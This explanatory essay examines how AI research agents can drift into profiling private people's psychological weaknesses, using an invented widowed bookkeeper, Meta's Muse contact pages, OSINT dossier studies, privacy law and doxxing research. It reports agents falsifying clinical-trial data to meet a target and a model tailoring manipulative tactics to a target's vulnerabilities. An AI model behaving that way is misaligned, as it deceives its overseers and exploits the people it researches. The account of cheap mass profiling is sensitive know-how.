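# Refusing to profile people's psychological vulnerabilities in AI research tasks

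## What a susceptibility profile is and how an agent comes to write one

A susceptibility profile describes a named person's psychological weaknesses or circumstances in a way that shows how someone could influence that person. Fraudsters and interrogators have long made such profiles. AI systems that research people can now write them too, sometimes without being asked. The people who build and use these systems have to decide where the research should stop.

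The systems in question are agents, meaning AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as web search, files and email, rather than answering one message at a time as a plain chatbot does. Muse, an assistant for the general public, is a current example. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes how a person states a goal and Muse helps draw up a plan, then opens a browser, fills in forms and negotiates on the person's behalf. It keeps working after the person closes the app, and comes back when something changes or when it needs approval, for instance before sending an email.

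The requester is the person or organisation that gives the agent the task. The subject is the person being researched, who usually doesn't know about it. The hard cases mostly involve private individuals, meaning people who hold no public office or comparable public role. Office-holders also count as private individuals in matters unconnected with their office, so a mayor is a private individual when the research is about her divorce but not when it is about the city's budget.

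Much of this research is open-source intelligence (OSINT), the collection and analysis of information that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as news reports, company registers and public posts. Journalists, fraud investigators and security firms do it every day. It used to take hours of skilled work per person, which protected people nobody thought worth the expense. That protection is weakening. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen et al., 2026) found that agents matched professional investigators at an eighteenth of the cost.

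### Facts, inference and link

A susceptibility profile has three parts:

- facts about a named person
- an inference from those facts to a weakness, such as grief, loneliness, debt or a need for approval
- a link from that weakness to something the requester wants the person to do.

A weakness here means a condition that makes it harder for someone to weigh a request or turn it down. An interest in cycling does not count, even if a salesperson could use it. An agent that wrongly infers that a woman is lonely and advises the requester on that basis has still written a susceptibility profile. The link can be as slight as a remark that she will be receptive just now, and need not be a detailed plan.

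Several familiar documents have some of these parts but not all. A contact record gives a person's name, job title and contact details, but it has no inference about a weakness and no link to something the requester wants from the person. A dossier collects facts about one named person from several sources, but however long it is, it lacks that link. A due-diligence report, which a company commissions before hiring or doing business with someone, may include an inferred weakness such as heavy debt. It lacks the link because the company uses the report to make its own decision, not to influence the subject's. A market segment describes a group of likely customers, sometimes with their worries and the message that suits them, but it doesn't name a person. A clinical or protective assessment, such as a bank's note that a customer is at risk of fraud, also lacks the link.

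A dossier can go very deep without becoming a susceptibility profile. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts what a stranger can learn about someone into three tiers, based on how much inference and combining of sources it takes. The shallowest tier holds details that a source states outright, such as an email address. The second holds details that a reader can infer from a single text, such as the writer's city from a complaint about traffic. The deepest holds patterns that appear only when someone combines several unrelated sources. This is aggregation, which means joining separately available facts so that they reveal more together than each does alone.

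These tiers measure how hard a finding is to reach, not what a requester could do with it. A newspaper may openly report a person's grief, while an agent may need a dozen sources to work out where she had her first job. An agent therefore cannot decide where to stop by depth alone. The contents of a profile do not always reveal its purpose either. Chen and colleagues list motives that include phishing (fraud by deceptive message), the screening of candidates by headhunters and personalised shopping recommendations, and the same profile could serve all three.

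The protective assessment is the kind of document most similar to a susceptibility profile. *An LLM Agent-based Framework for Whaling Countermeasures* (Miyamoto, Iimura and Michishita, 2026) describes a system designed to defend Japanese academics against whaling, which is phishing aimed at people with high authority in an organisation. One agent builds what the researchers call a vulnerability profile of a professor from public information about her positions, the funds she controls, her communication habits, her yearly cycle of grants and conferences, and her co-authors and committees. A second agent uses that profile to identify situations in which a fraudster might strike. A third uses both to write a defence profile, which serves as instructions for checking her incoming mail.

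The researchers adapted this design from an attack method. Heiding and colleagues had earlier built a "Personalized Vulnerability Profile" of each participant in an experiment, which a language model used to write a phishing email to that person. According to Miyamoto and colleagues, those profiles held information such as occupation, affiliation, research field and interests. None of these is a psychological weakness, so an agent cannot rely on the word "vulnerability" to judge a request. A defensive profile can also be used for an attack. Anyone who obtained a professor's profile would have most of the material for a phishing email to her and would need to add only the link. The profile protects her as long as it stays with her or with people whose job is to protect her.

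### A recently widowed bookkeeper

Denise Harrow, an invented person, is 58 and keeps the books for a building-supplies wholesaler in a small town. Like most people, she has left public traces. The firm's staff page lists her name, job and telephone number. On a professional networking site she mentions nineteen years with the firm and a payroll certificate from last year. In February the local paper carried a death notice for her husband that named her. In April she thanked her choir on its public page for their meals and lifts, and added that the weekends were the hard part. In May she asked on a community page for a good estate agent, because the house was too much on one wage.

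An agent could turn these traces into four quite different texts.

| Form | What the agent would write |
|---|---|
| List of facts | Bookkeeper, nineteen years at the same wholesaler. Payroll certificate last year. Husband died in February. Sings in a choir. Wants to sell her house. |
| Dossier | Denise Harrow, 58, has kept the wholesaler's books for nineteen years. Since her husband's death in February she has probably lived alone, on a single wage, in a house that she intends to sell. Each statement carries its source and date. |
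| Market segment | Recently widowed women aged 55 to 65, in work and about to sell a home, often feel unsure about money and respond to reassurance. |
| Susceptibility profile | Denise Harrow is lonely and anxious about money. An approach that offers company and relief from worry is the likeliest to win her agreement. |

The susceptibility profile is much shorter than the dossier and contains fewer facts, so an agent that checked only how much personal information its report contained would release the profile and withhold the dossier. The segment becomes a susceptibility profile as soon as an agent applies it to a name on a customer list, which takes no further research.

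Suppose three people each give an agent a task that involves her. An investigator looking into invoices that the wholesaler paid twice asks for background on the bookkeeper and advice on interviewing her so that she talks openly. A marketer at a financial advisory firm supplies a list of local people and asks how best to approach each one. A recruiter whose client needs an experienced bookkeeper asks which offer would be most likely to persuade this one to change jobs.

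None of them mentions a weakness, and each has a legitimate interest in some of the facts. The investigator needs to know who could authorise a payment, the marketer needs to know whether the woman has any use for financial advice, and the recruiter needs to know what she can do and what hours would suit her. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* prohibits users from having agents build profiles based on people's personal circumstances, but a rule like this is hard to apply at this point because nobody has asked for a profile.

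### From an open-ended goal to a profile

To handle the marketer's request, the agent opens the wholesaler's staff page to check that it has the right person. It searches for her name, finds the death notice and saves it because the name and the town match. It reads the choir's page and the community page for the same reason. It notes that a widow who sells a house may soon have money to invest, which a financial adviser might fairly want to know. Then it ranks its notes by relevance to the goal, which puts the death and the remark about weekends near the top. Finally, it drafts a recommendation to mention her loss early, be warm and offer to relieve her of worrying about money. Each of these steps would look harmless to a reviewer who went through them one at a time.

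The agent's drift into profiling starts with the marketer's goal. He asked for the best approach, and the only measure of "best" he gave is whether she agrees to a meeting. By that measure, her loneliness is useful in the same way as her pension arrangements, and nothing in the request distinguishes the two. Yet the agent could have used the death notice for her benefit, by advising the marketer to wait until autumn or to keep her husband's name off the envelope. The text becomes a susceptibility profile at the sentence where the agent gives her weakness as a reason she will say yes.

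The ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, has anticipated part of this. The new risks it lists for agents include organisations defining their purposes too broadly in order to allow open-ended tasks, and agents processing more personal information than a task requires. It also warns that agents may unintentionally infer special category data, such as health, religion, political opinion and sexual orientation, which European and British law protect most strictly. A legal commentary on the ICO's report in Inside Privacy links these unexpected inferences to open-ended goals in particular. Loneliness and money worries are not in themselves special category data, however, so an agent could avoid every protected category and still write the profile of Denise Harrow.

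Meta's AI agent Muse keeps records about people without anyone requesting each one. TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) analyzes the agent's internal instructions, which tell Muse to update its pages every hour. These pages cover the user and people the user has mentioned in chats, messages and emails, even if those people don't use Muse. According to Tech Times' *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026), which relays WIRED's reporting, a page has headings for facts, history and the relationship. Muse is told to note how close the user and the other person are and what the relationship appears to need. Under the heading "Strengthening", it suggests things like conversation starters and dates to remember. Meta did not dispute TIME's findings, and a spokesperson said that Muse remembers what matters to users, including information they choose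 to share about others, so that it can be helpful.

Under the three-part definition, such a page is a dossier with some inference added. It lacks the link as long as the suggestions serve the friendship, but if the user later asked Muse to talk the friend into a loan, the page would already contain most of the material. The instructions about the user come closer to a susceptibility profile. TIME quotes a sample entry, "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM", which ties a person's state at a certain hour to how likely they are to follow the assistant's suggestions. Although the entry is an example in a prompt rather than a record of a real user, and late-evening receptiveness may be only a habit, it was written to show what a useful note looks like.

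Two experiments bear on whether agents given an innocent goal adopt means that nobody requested. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested twelve language models on 40 simulated office tasks, each with explicit rules and a performance target. In one task, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model declared the laboratory values of the other 25 to be data errors and overwrote them. Each task had one version that ordered the agent to reach the target and another that only stated it. Even in the second version, nine of the twelve models committed intentional violations in at least a quarter of their runs. Grok-4.20 had the highest rate, 56.4%, and Claude Opus 4.7 had no intentional violations.

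The misconduct in these tasks was mostly falsified data and gamed checks, so the percentages don't measure how often an agent would profile a bookkeeper, and newer models have since come out. The mechanism still applies, however, because a target alone, with no bad instruction, was enough to lead agents to use bad means. One model's clean record shows that this is avoidable. Li and colleagues also found that models often judged their own runs unethical when asked afterwards. This is a reason to have an agent review its whole report once it is finished, since it may then apply the judgement it failed to apply while working.

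*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which one language model tried to persuade another, which played a person with a set character: emotionally sensitive, conflict-averse, gullible, anxious or resilient. The persuader could see the character description in only some conversations. When it could, it fitted its unethical tactics to the person's weakness and used them more, even when its goal was ethically neutral. It also used them more when it stood to benefit or was under pressure to succeed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most harmful tasks outright but used unethical tactics heavily in the ones it accepted, so how often a model refuses bad requests is a poor guide to how it behaves in a task that looks acceptable.

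The study tested models from 2024, and none of their targets were human. Liu and colleagues also told the models what the targets' weaknesses were, so their result concerns whether a model uses a weakness it knows about and leaves open whether an agent would look for one. The bookkeeper is more likely to face an agent that already knows her weakness anyway. The marketer's agent learned of her grief while checking that it had the right person, and had it in its notes from then on.

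An agent that refused all three tasks would turn away requesters who may have ordinary business with the bookkeeper. It can instead do the legitimate part of each task, leave out the rest and say so. If it leaves out only the link, a marketer who reads that she is lonely and short of money can still work it out. If it also leaves out the inference, the investigator still learns of her debt, which may be evidence, since a person who took money from the firm may have needed it, but would also be a means of pressing her in the interview. If it leaves out the facts too, the recruiter loses the nineteen years of experience that make her worth approaching. The agent therefore needs a way to decide, finding by finding, what belongs in the report.

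## Public facts gathered into a dossier, and doxxing

The simplest rule for an agent would be to report anything that is already public. Under that rule, it could report every trace of Denise Harrow. Her employer put her name on its staff page, the local paper printed the death notice, and she wrote the rest herself on pages that anyone can open. American law has long followed a similar rule. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the rules on civil wrongs, people can sue over publicity given to their private lives, but not over further publicity given to facts that are already public.

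The rule protects the freedom to read a newspaper, remember it and tell a friend about it. A ban on combining two published facts would hamper reporters, historians and tenants checking on a landlord, and it would be almost impossible to enforce. On this view, an agent that reads public pages for a requester does only what the requester could have done alone.

In practice, the marketer would not have done this research without an agent, because he has a long list of names and no adviser spends an afternoon on each person to learn which choir she sings in. The remark about weekends therefore stayed among people who knew her until agents made the search quick.

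### Practical obscurity and the mosaic theory

Lawyers call this protection practical obscurity. The information is open to anyone, but finding it takes so much effort that hardly anyone does. The term comes from *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, which the United States Supreme Court decided in 1989. A journalist and the Reporters Committee had asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. Most entries in such a record are public somewhere, in a courthouse or a police station, but the justices let the FBI withhold the record. They saw a "vast difference" between papers that someone might find by searching archives across the country and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". A dossier is also a summary in one place,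 though the ruling puts no duty on a private agent because it concerned only what the government must release under freedom of information law.

The Court of Justice of the European Union applied similar reasoning to search engines in *Google Spain* (2014). Mario Costeja González had complained that a Google search for his name led to two newspaper notices from 1998 announcing the auction of his property to recover social security debts. He had settled the matter years before. Spain's data protection authority rejected his complaint against the newspaper, which had printed the notices lawfully, but upheld the one against Google. The court agreed that the newspaper and Google could be treated differently. It reasoned that a search for a name gives a structured overview of a person's life and joins facts that would otherwise be very hard to connect.

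A person can therefore ask a search engine to remove a link from the results for their name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant, no longer relevant or excessive. The search engine may keep the link if the public has a stronger interest in it, for instance because of the person's role in public life. The notices could stay in the newspaper's archive. An agent's report on a named person is more like a page of search results than the newspaper, but it goes further because the agent also reads the pages and writes down what they show together.

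American judges have also considered aggregation in a case about police surveillance. Police suspected Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner, of dealing drugs, so they attached a GPS tracker to a car he used and followed it for four weeks. Any passer-by could have seen him on any one of those trips, but a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Maynard* (2010) that the whole month revealed what no single trip did. Someone who knows all of a man's movements can work out whether he goes to church every week, drinks heavily, cheats on his wife or is having medical treatment. This reasoning is called the mosaic theory, after the way tiles form a picture only when put together.

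The Supreme Court upheld the result in *United States v. Jones* (2012), but on the narrower ground that the police had intruded on the car itself. Five of the nine justices wrote or joined opinions that treated long-term tracking as a privacy problem in its own right. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court ruled five to four that police must get a warrant before obtaining a week or more of a suspect's mobile phone location records, largely because such records reveal so much.

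These decisions apply the Fourth Amendment, which restrains the government and not a financial adviser. The legal scholar Orin Kerr also pointed out a practical weakness in the mosaic theory in 2012. Courts have no good way to decide how much information makes a mosaic, so surveillance that is lawful on the first day becomes unlawful at some later, unspecified point. An agent that judged a dossier by counting its facts would also have no good way to set the limit.

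### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a test that does not depend on how much information is gathered, in a 2004 article and her book *Privacy in Context* (2010). People share information in settings such as friendship, work and medicine, and each setting has norms about who may pass on what to whom. A flow of information has contextual integrity when it follows the norms of the setting it came from. Nissenbaum rejects the division of information into private information and public information that anyone is free to use.

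Five parameters describe a flow of information: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information is shared, such as in confidence, for payment, with consent or under a legal duty. Changing one parameter can breach a norm even if the words stay the same. For example, a patient can properly share her diagnosis with her doctor, but the doctor would breach a norm by passing it to her employer.

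The bookkeeper's remark that weekends were the hard part shows how much can change.

| Parameter | On the choir's page | In the marketer's report |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Denise Harrow | Denise Harrow |
| Sender | Denise Harrow | The agent |
| Recipient | The choir and the people who follow its page | A financial advisory firm |
| Type of information | Thanks to friends, with a word on how she is coping | A sign of loneliness |
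| Transmission principle | She offers it freely to people who helped her | The agent copies it without her knowledge, to help win a client |

The other traces lead to different conclusions. A death notice is meant for the whole town, so that people can offer condolences or know to keep their distance, and an agent that advised the marketer to wait until autumn would be using it much as the family intended. Her question about estate agents invited answers from strangers, including estate agents hoping for her business. It is less clear whether a financial adviser should use the same question to infer that she will soon have money to invest, because she told her neighbours about the house in order to sell it. The recruiter can use her nineteen years of experience and her payroll certificate without difficulty, since people post such things on a networking site so that employers will find them.

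Under contextual integrity, then, the recruiter gets nearly everything he needs and the marketer doesn't get the remark about weekends, a distinction the rule about public information could not make. Two difficulties remain. The first is that Nissenbaum treats a breach of norms only as a reason against a new practice, which may still be justified if it serves people's interests and the purposes of the setting better than the old norms did. If the bookkeeper had in fact stolen from the wholesaler, an investigator could have good reason to use information she had meant for other readers.

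The norms of an open web page are also disputable. When the bookkeeper posted her thank-you note on the choir's page, she could foresee that strangers would read it, since some of the page's visitors are strangers. She had little reason to expect that a firm would keep the note, match it with a death notice and plan a sales call around it, because nobody had ever found that worth doing to a bookkeeper. The marketer may say that whoever posts in public accepts every reader, but being willing to let a stranger read a note is different from agreeing to that use of it.

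### The objection that aggregation adds no new fact

A defender of the dossier can accept these points about expectations and still object that the agent has revealed nothing. They could argue that the agent was allowed to read each page and every fact was already public, so it should also be allowed to put those facts together.

But combining public facts can reveal something that none of them reveals alone. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) cites the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's finding that a postcode, a date of birth and a gender, each shared by many people, are together enough to identify 87% of people in the United States. Similarly, in the bookkeeper's case, it takes both the death notice and the question about estate agents to show that a woman living alone will soon have the proceeds of a house.

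Acts that are harmless on their own can also add up to harm. A man who walks past a woman's house once has done nothing to her, but if he does it every night for a month, she may rightly call the police. An agent can also draw wrong conclusions from the facts it gathers, and the dossier then contains false claims that were not in its sources.

Aggregating public facts is not wrong in itself. Biographers, fraud investigators and reporters who piece together a politician's business interests all rely on it. But an agent is responsible for the conclusions it draws from combining those facts, even when every source was public. Whether it should draw them depends on who will receive them and for what purpose.

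### Dossiers on consenting volunteers

Paleka and colleagues directly tested how well practical obscurity still protects people. They built an agent that compiles dossiers from online sources open to the public, and ran it on people who had agreed to be investigated. Antipov (2026) reported for a Russian security news site, in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, that the agent starts from a name and enough detail to tell the person from namesakes. It then searches social networks, public registers, websites, photographs and commercial databases, including services that search data from past leaks. It had no access to closed government or company systems.

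The leaked data is public only in the sense that anyone can look it up. Neither the shop that lost it in a break-in nor the people it describes chose to publish it. A rule that allowed an agent to report whatever anyone can look up would cover both this data and a staff page.

The researchers produced dossiers on about 140 volunteers. The dossiers averaged 12,800 words and 12 photographs, and cost about $100 each to make. Eighty-nine volunteers read their dossier in full and completed a questionnaire. The results below come from the paper's abstract, from Antipov and from a Chinese article, 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* ("AI can now doxx anyone", 2026).

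| What the volunteers reported | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the dossier, average rating | 8.2 out of 10 |
| Found at least one error | 97% |
| Found at least one fact that surprised them or seemed very hard to find | 80% |
| Surprising findings per dossier, median | 11 |
| Human work needed for a comparable dossier, median estimate | 30 hours |
| Doubted that a human specialist could have done it | 12% |
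| Saw a serious potential for harm | 27% |
| Thought AI assistants should usually refuse such tasks | 42% |
| Thought AI assistants should usually help | 14% |

The dossiers could be rated highly for accuracy even though nearly all contained errors, because they are long. Antipov reports that when the researchers checked 20 volunteers' dossiers in detail, about 3% of the statements were false and another 2% could not be confirmed or refuted. At that rate, a dossier with 400 entries would contain about 12 false statements, and a reader who had found other details correct would have little reason to doubt the false ones. In one case, the agent identified a family's cat, which had its own Facebook page, as a volunteer's sister. More seriously, it wrongly accused one volunteer of exaggerating professional achievements, which the volunteer thought could end a career. According to 爱范儿, 13% of the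 false statements that the study assessed could have done serious harm.

The correct findings could also cause harm. The agent worked out that two of one volunteer's relationships had overlapped, exposing an affair that the volunteer confirmed and had believed was well hidden. Another volunteer was sure that no website listed the home address in the dossier and concluded that the agent must have deduced it. The agent also found a relative in a psychiatric institution, and a father who had disappeared years earlier, which most of that volunteer's friends did not know. Nobody had asked the agent to look for weaknesses, but a requester could use the affair to threaten someone, and a fraudster could build a story around the missing father. A thorough investigation of one person also reveals information about relatives and partners, and those in these dossiers had not consented.

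To compare the agent with humans, the researchers hired three professional investigators at an average of $72 an hour. The investigators and the agent answered the same 88 questions about seven of the volunteers, covering topics such as family, romantic relationships and where they lived. The investigators could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services. In about four hours per case, at an average cost of $284, they answered 55% of the questions correctly. The agent reached the same score for $16. With $70 to spend, it reached 78% and answered 15 questions that none of the investigators had solved.

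At these prices, a marketer could have 500 people researched to the investigators' standard for about $8,000 instead of $142,000. A marketing campaign can afford $8,000, so practical obscurity no longer protects someone like a bookkeeper.

The comparison covered only seven people, all volunteers, who may differ from people who would never sign up for such a study. The investigators also had to stay online, so they could not interview neighbours, visit addresses or consult records that exist only on paper, as they ordinarily would. The result shows that agents are much cheaper at desk research, but leaves open how they would compare with investigators who could also work offline. The accuracy ratings are more reliable in one respect, since few people are better placed than the subject to know whether a claim about a hidden relationship is true.

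爱范儿 reports that one volunteer also tried to mislead the agent with decoys, including an invented girlfriend thanked in a paper's acknowledgements, a false birth year and home town, and slightly altered dates for an internship. The agent wrote in the dossier that its subject seemed to be practising mild, deliberate concealment. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, which was to make the agent use an extra 5% of its budget. A trial on one person proves little, but this one doesn't support the hope that careful people can protect themselves.

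Of the volunteers, 42% wanted assistants to usually refuse, three times as many as wanted them to usually help, but 44% gave neither answer. The volunteers had just read 12,800 words about themselves, which may have made them stricter than the general public, but people who agree to be profiled are probably more relaxed about it than most. The question also covered profiling in general, without distinguishing a background check from advice on how to make someone give in. The answers therefore support caution by default but are little help in deciding where an agent should draw the line.

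The researchers kept the agent's implementation private. They want AI companies to treat intrusive investigations of ordinary people as a serious form of misuse and to test models for it before release, as they already do for cyberattacks.

### Three kinds of doxxing

Doxxing is the publication of identifying or private information about a person without their consent. It makes the information available to anyone who might use it to harm that person, whereas a dossier that stays with one requester can do harm only through that requester. The word comes from hackers' slang for "dropping docs" on a rival. In *Doxing: A Conceptual Analysis* (2016), the philosopher David Douglas distinguished three kinds by what the victim loses.

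- Deanonymising doxxing reveals who is behind an anonymous or pseudonymous identity. If the bookkeeper wrote under another name in a forum for widows, someone could attach her real name to those posts.
- Targeting doxxing reveals details that let strangers find or reach a person, such as a home address. It takes away obscurity, and with it physical safety.
- Delegitimising doxxing reveals intimate information that damages a person's credibility. Someone could publish the bookkeeper's money worries next to the story of the invoices that the wholesaler paid twice, and leave the town to draw its own conclusion.

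The three kinds of doxxing often occur together. A delegitimising post gives strangers a reason to harass someone, and they can act on it once they have the person's address. The volunteers' dossiers contained material for all three kinds, since the agent linked anonymous accounts to their owners, found home addresses and uncovered affairs.

Douglas argues that doxxing may be justified if it reveals wrongdoing, the public has an interest in knowing about it, and the publisher releases only what is needed to show it. His examples include the blog Gawker's naming of Violentacrez, a notorious user of the discussion site Reddit. Even when doxxing is justified on these grounds, he objects to adding information that lets people hunt the wrongdoer down. Releasing only what is needed is also a good rule for an investigator's report, which may need to establish that a bookkeeper approved a payment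 but will hardly ever need to include where she lives.

Identifying the person behind a pseudonymous account used to take skill and time, which kept most such accounts safe. Lermen and colleagues found that language models can now do it on a large scale. Given full internet access, their agent identified users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and participants in Anthropic Interviewer, a project in which an AI system conducted interviews. In further tests with known answers, the researchers matched forum accounts to professional profiles, accounts in one film community to accounts in another, and two halves of the same person's posting history. In their best result, the method found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best method without language models found almost none at that precision.

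An error rate of one in ten, which a researcher would consider low, is alarming for the person wrongly named. In August 2017, amateur investigators on social media mistook Kyle Quinn, an engineering professor in Arkansas, for a man photographed at a white nationalist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. Quinn had been in Arkansas on the evening of the march. According to *The New York Times*, strangers demanded his dismissal and posted his home address, and he and his wife spent the weekend at a colleague's house.

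There are many stories about doxxing victims but little measured evidence of how doxxing affects them. A 2018 study by Qiqi Chen, Ko Ling Chan and Anne Cheung used a questionnaire completed by 2,120 secondary school students in Hong Kong. Students whose personal information others had disclosed without consent reported more symptoms of depression, anxiety and stress than other students. Because the students answered only once, the study cannot show whether the disclosure or the symptoms came first, and unhappy teenagers may be easier targets for classmates. The association is still what one would expect if doxxing caused harm. Hong Kong made doxxing a crime in 2021.

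For *Fifteen Minutes of Unwanted Fame* (2017), Peter Snyder and colleagues used software to search more than 1.7 million text files posted over about thirteen weeks on three websites where doxxers were active. About 0.3% of the files were doxes. They named men more often than women, and the motives doxxers gave most often were justice and revenge. The researchers then monitored the social media accounts listed in the doxes. The owners were more likely than other users to close their accounts, which suggests that victims withdrew from public life online. This evidence does not depend on anyone's memory or willingness to answer, but an account's status cannot show whether its owner lost a job or had to move house.

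Both studies date from before AI agents could investigate people. Doxxers then needed a strong enough motive to research a victim themselves, which fits the prominence of revenge. People with weaker motives may start doxxing if agents can compile the dossiers for them, but neither study can show how many.

### Harm without publication

A susceptibility profile and a dox both describe a named person without that person's consent. Both usually combine separate pieces of information, and both take information out of the setting in which the person shared it. Delegitimising doxxing, which aims to discredit its target, may use the same finding as a profile, since a remark about money troubles can be used to shame someone publicly or to sell her something.

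A susceptibility profile, however, can be used without being published. The marketer gains nothing by publishing what the agent told him about the bookkeeper, and would probably prefer to keep it from his competitors. He reads two sentences about her, then telephones her and is kind. A victim of doxxing usually finds out within hours because strangers start to write, but the bookkeeper would hear only from one pleasant man who seemed to understand what the past months had been like.

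Doxxing victims can respond to what was done to them. Quinn could tell reporters that he had been elsewhere, and the people in Snyder's files could close their accounts. The bookkeeper does not know about the profile, so she has no reason to complain to a regulator, warn her friends or ask the firm what it holds on her. Surveys cannot count victims who are unaware of what happened to them, so a lack of reported cases is weak evidence that susceptibility profiles are rare or harmless.

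Errors in doxxing also have different effects from errors in a susceptibility profile. A false dox can ruin a stranger, as it nearly did in Arkansas. If the agent wrongly concludes that the bookkeeper is lonely, the marketer's sympathy will probably just puzzle her, and he will move on to the next name. Better research therefore makes doxxing safer for bystanders, but it makes a susceptibility profile more dangerous to its subject, because a more accurate profile is easier to use against her.

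Once the agent has searched, she no longer has a say in who approaches her as a grieving woman and who approaches her as a bookkeeper. She loses this even if she never learns of the profile and the adviser's product is sound. A defender might reply that in that case nothing bad has happened to her. Whether that is right depends on what is wrong with exploiting a weakness, which is a separate question from privacy.

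An agent that checked only for home addresses, telephone numbers or a plan to publish would catch most doxxing but miss the profile of Denise Harrow, which has none of them. It would also need to consider what its conclusions are for.

Meta's Muse keeps pages on its users' contacts, an example of how ordinary unpublished dossiers have become. TIME found that these pages record how people met, what they have quarrelled about and the "tensions and alliances" within a social group. Users can read the instructions behind the pages in Muse's file browser. Muse had about four million users in early October 2026, so the pages may well describe more people than chose to install it.

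This is not doxxing, because nobody publishes the pages. Meta says that it does not share the data with its advertising system or with other people's agents, and that it plans an encryption option that would keep even Meta from accessing the data. The user also already knows much of what the pages contain. But the flow of information, in Nissenbaum's terms, has changed. A friend who writes to a user about her divorce is confiding in one person, who would normally remember some of it and forget the rest, but Muse files what she wrote under her name.

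Muse's agents are also instructed to share lessons with one another, with names removed, such as when nudges are most persuasive. Removing the names protects the user the lesson came from, but it protects the next user less, because an agent can apply a general finding about what works on people in a certain state to a specific user whose state it has on file.

Meta responds to such worries by saying that each person controls their own Muse and can tell it to forget things. But a friend who has never installed Muse doesn't have one to instruct. If an agent's page about her wrongly says that she is lonely or short of money, she is unlikely to find out, and the agent may keep treating it as true.

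## How well personality and weaknesses can be inferred

How often an agent would be wrong about someone like Denise Harrow depends on what it tries to infer. Her age, temperament and current loneliness are different kinds of fact, so researchers need for each a different ground truth, the answer they treat as correct when scoring a guess.

Demographic attributes such as age, sex, home town, occupation and income are the easiest to check, because the person knows the answer and a document such as a birth certificate or payslip can confirm it.

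Personality traits are lasting tendencies in how someone thinks, feels and behaves. Most psychologists describe them with the Big Five:

- openness, which covers curiosity and imagination
- conscientiousness, which covers order and dependability
- extraversion, which covers sociability and talkativeness
- agreeableness, which covers trust and cooperation
- neuroticism, the tendency to worry and become upset, whose opposite is emotional stability.

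Everyone has a true score on each of the five scales, but no document records it, so researchers compare a model's guess with the person's answers to a questionnaire, and sometimes with ratings by friends or relatives. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* that questionnaire answers partly reflect how people see themselves. A model that predicts those answers well has therefore predicted how people describe themselves, which may differ from their true scores.

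Grief, debt, addiction and loneliness are conditions a person is in for a time. A lender knows who is behind on payments and a clinician can diagnose an addiction, but the only evidence of loneliness is the person's own account. Evidence of these conditions also goes out of date. The bookkeeper found weekends hard in April, so an agent that reads her note in November may describe a state that has passed.

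A susceptibility profile also depends on the claim that a particular weakness would make a person comply. The only real test of that claim is what the person does when someone tries to exploit the weakness, so researchers have to use substitutes. *Assessing Socio-Cyber Vulnerability Using Survey and Social Media Data* (2026) scores Reddit users' vulnerability to scams partly from their writing style, treating certain wording as a sign of low confidence and low confidence as a sign of vulnerability. Both steps are plausible, but someone who writes timidly may still not fall for scams.

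### Early work on likes and posts

In 2013, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel used the Facebook likes of more than 58,000 American volunteers to predict facts about them, including their politics and personality. Given one Democrat and one Republican, their model identified which was which 85% of the time. Its personality predictions were less accurate, with correlations of about .3 to .4 with questionnaire results. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect match.

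Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared such a model with people in 2015. The model's judgments had an average correlation of .56 with the volunteers' own answers, compared with .49 for judgments by their Facebook friends. Both studies needed thousands of completed questionnaires to train the model, as well as access to likes.

Language models made that preparation unnecessary. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could infer attributes such as location, age and income from a Reddit user's posts, with about 85% of its first guesses correct. People who had studied the profiles, not the users themselves, supplied the answers used for scoring, so a mistake they shared with GPT-4 would have counted as correct. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), Peters and Matz found an average correlation of .29 when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4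 inferred personality from Facebook updates.

### Personality in recent studies

Results from 2025 and 2026 vary widely. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three language models, none of them trained for the task, on interviews in which American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The models' scores were compared with 518 complete questionnaires, and the correlation was at most .25 on any of the five personality traits.

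Yet when one model scored the same interviews three times, its answers hardly changed. If an agent misread a person and repeated the analysis to check, it would probably get the same wrong answer and could mistake that for confirmation. A requester can't rely on how sure the agent sounds, either. *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits* (2025) reports that the model's stated confidence had little to do with its accuracy.

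Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues tested newer methods on the same interviews. GPT-5 mini did no better than its predecessors without additional training. They trained GPT-4.1 mini on four fifths of the interviews, together with the questionnaire scores, and tested it on the rest. The correlation rose to .72 for conscientiousness and .63 for agreeableness, but the model still could not predict openness. The test group had only about a hundred people. The sample also mixed firefighters, patients and students, so the model may have partly learned to tell these groups apart.

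In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) used seven commercial models, with no training for the task, to score personality from people's spontaneous thoughts and video diaries. The models' scores agreed with the participants' personality questionnaires at least as well as ratings by other people usually do. One of the researchers, Colin Vize, said in the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind* that AI "can reliably uncover personality traits from everyday language".

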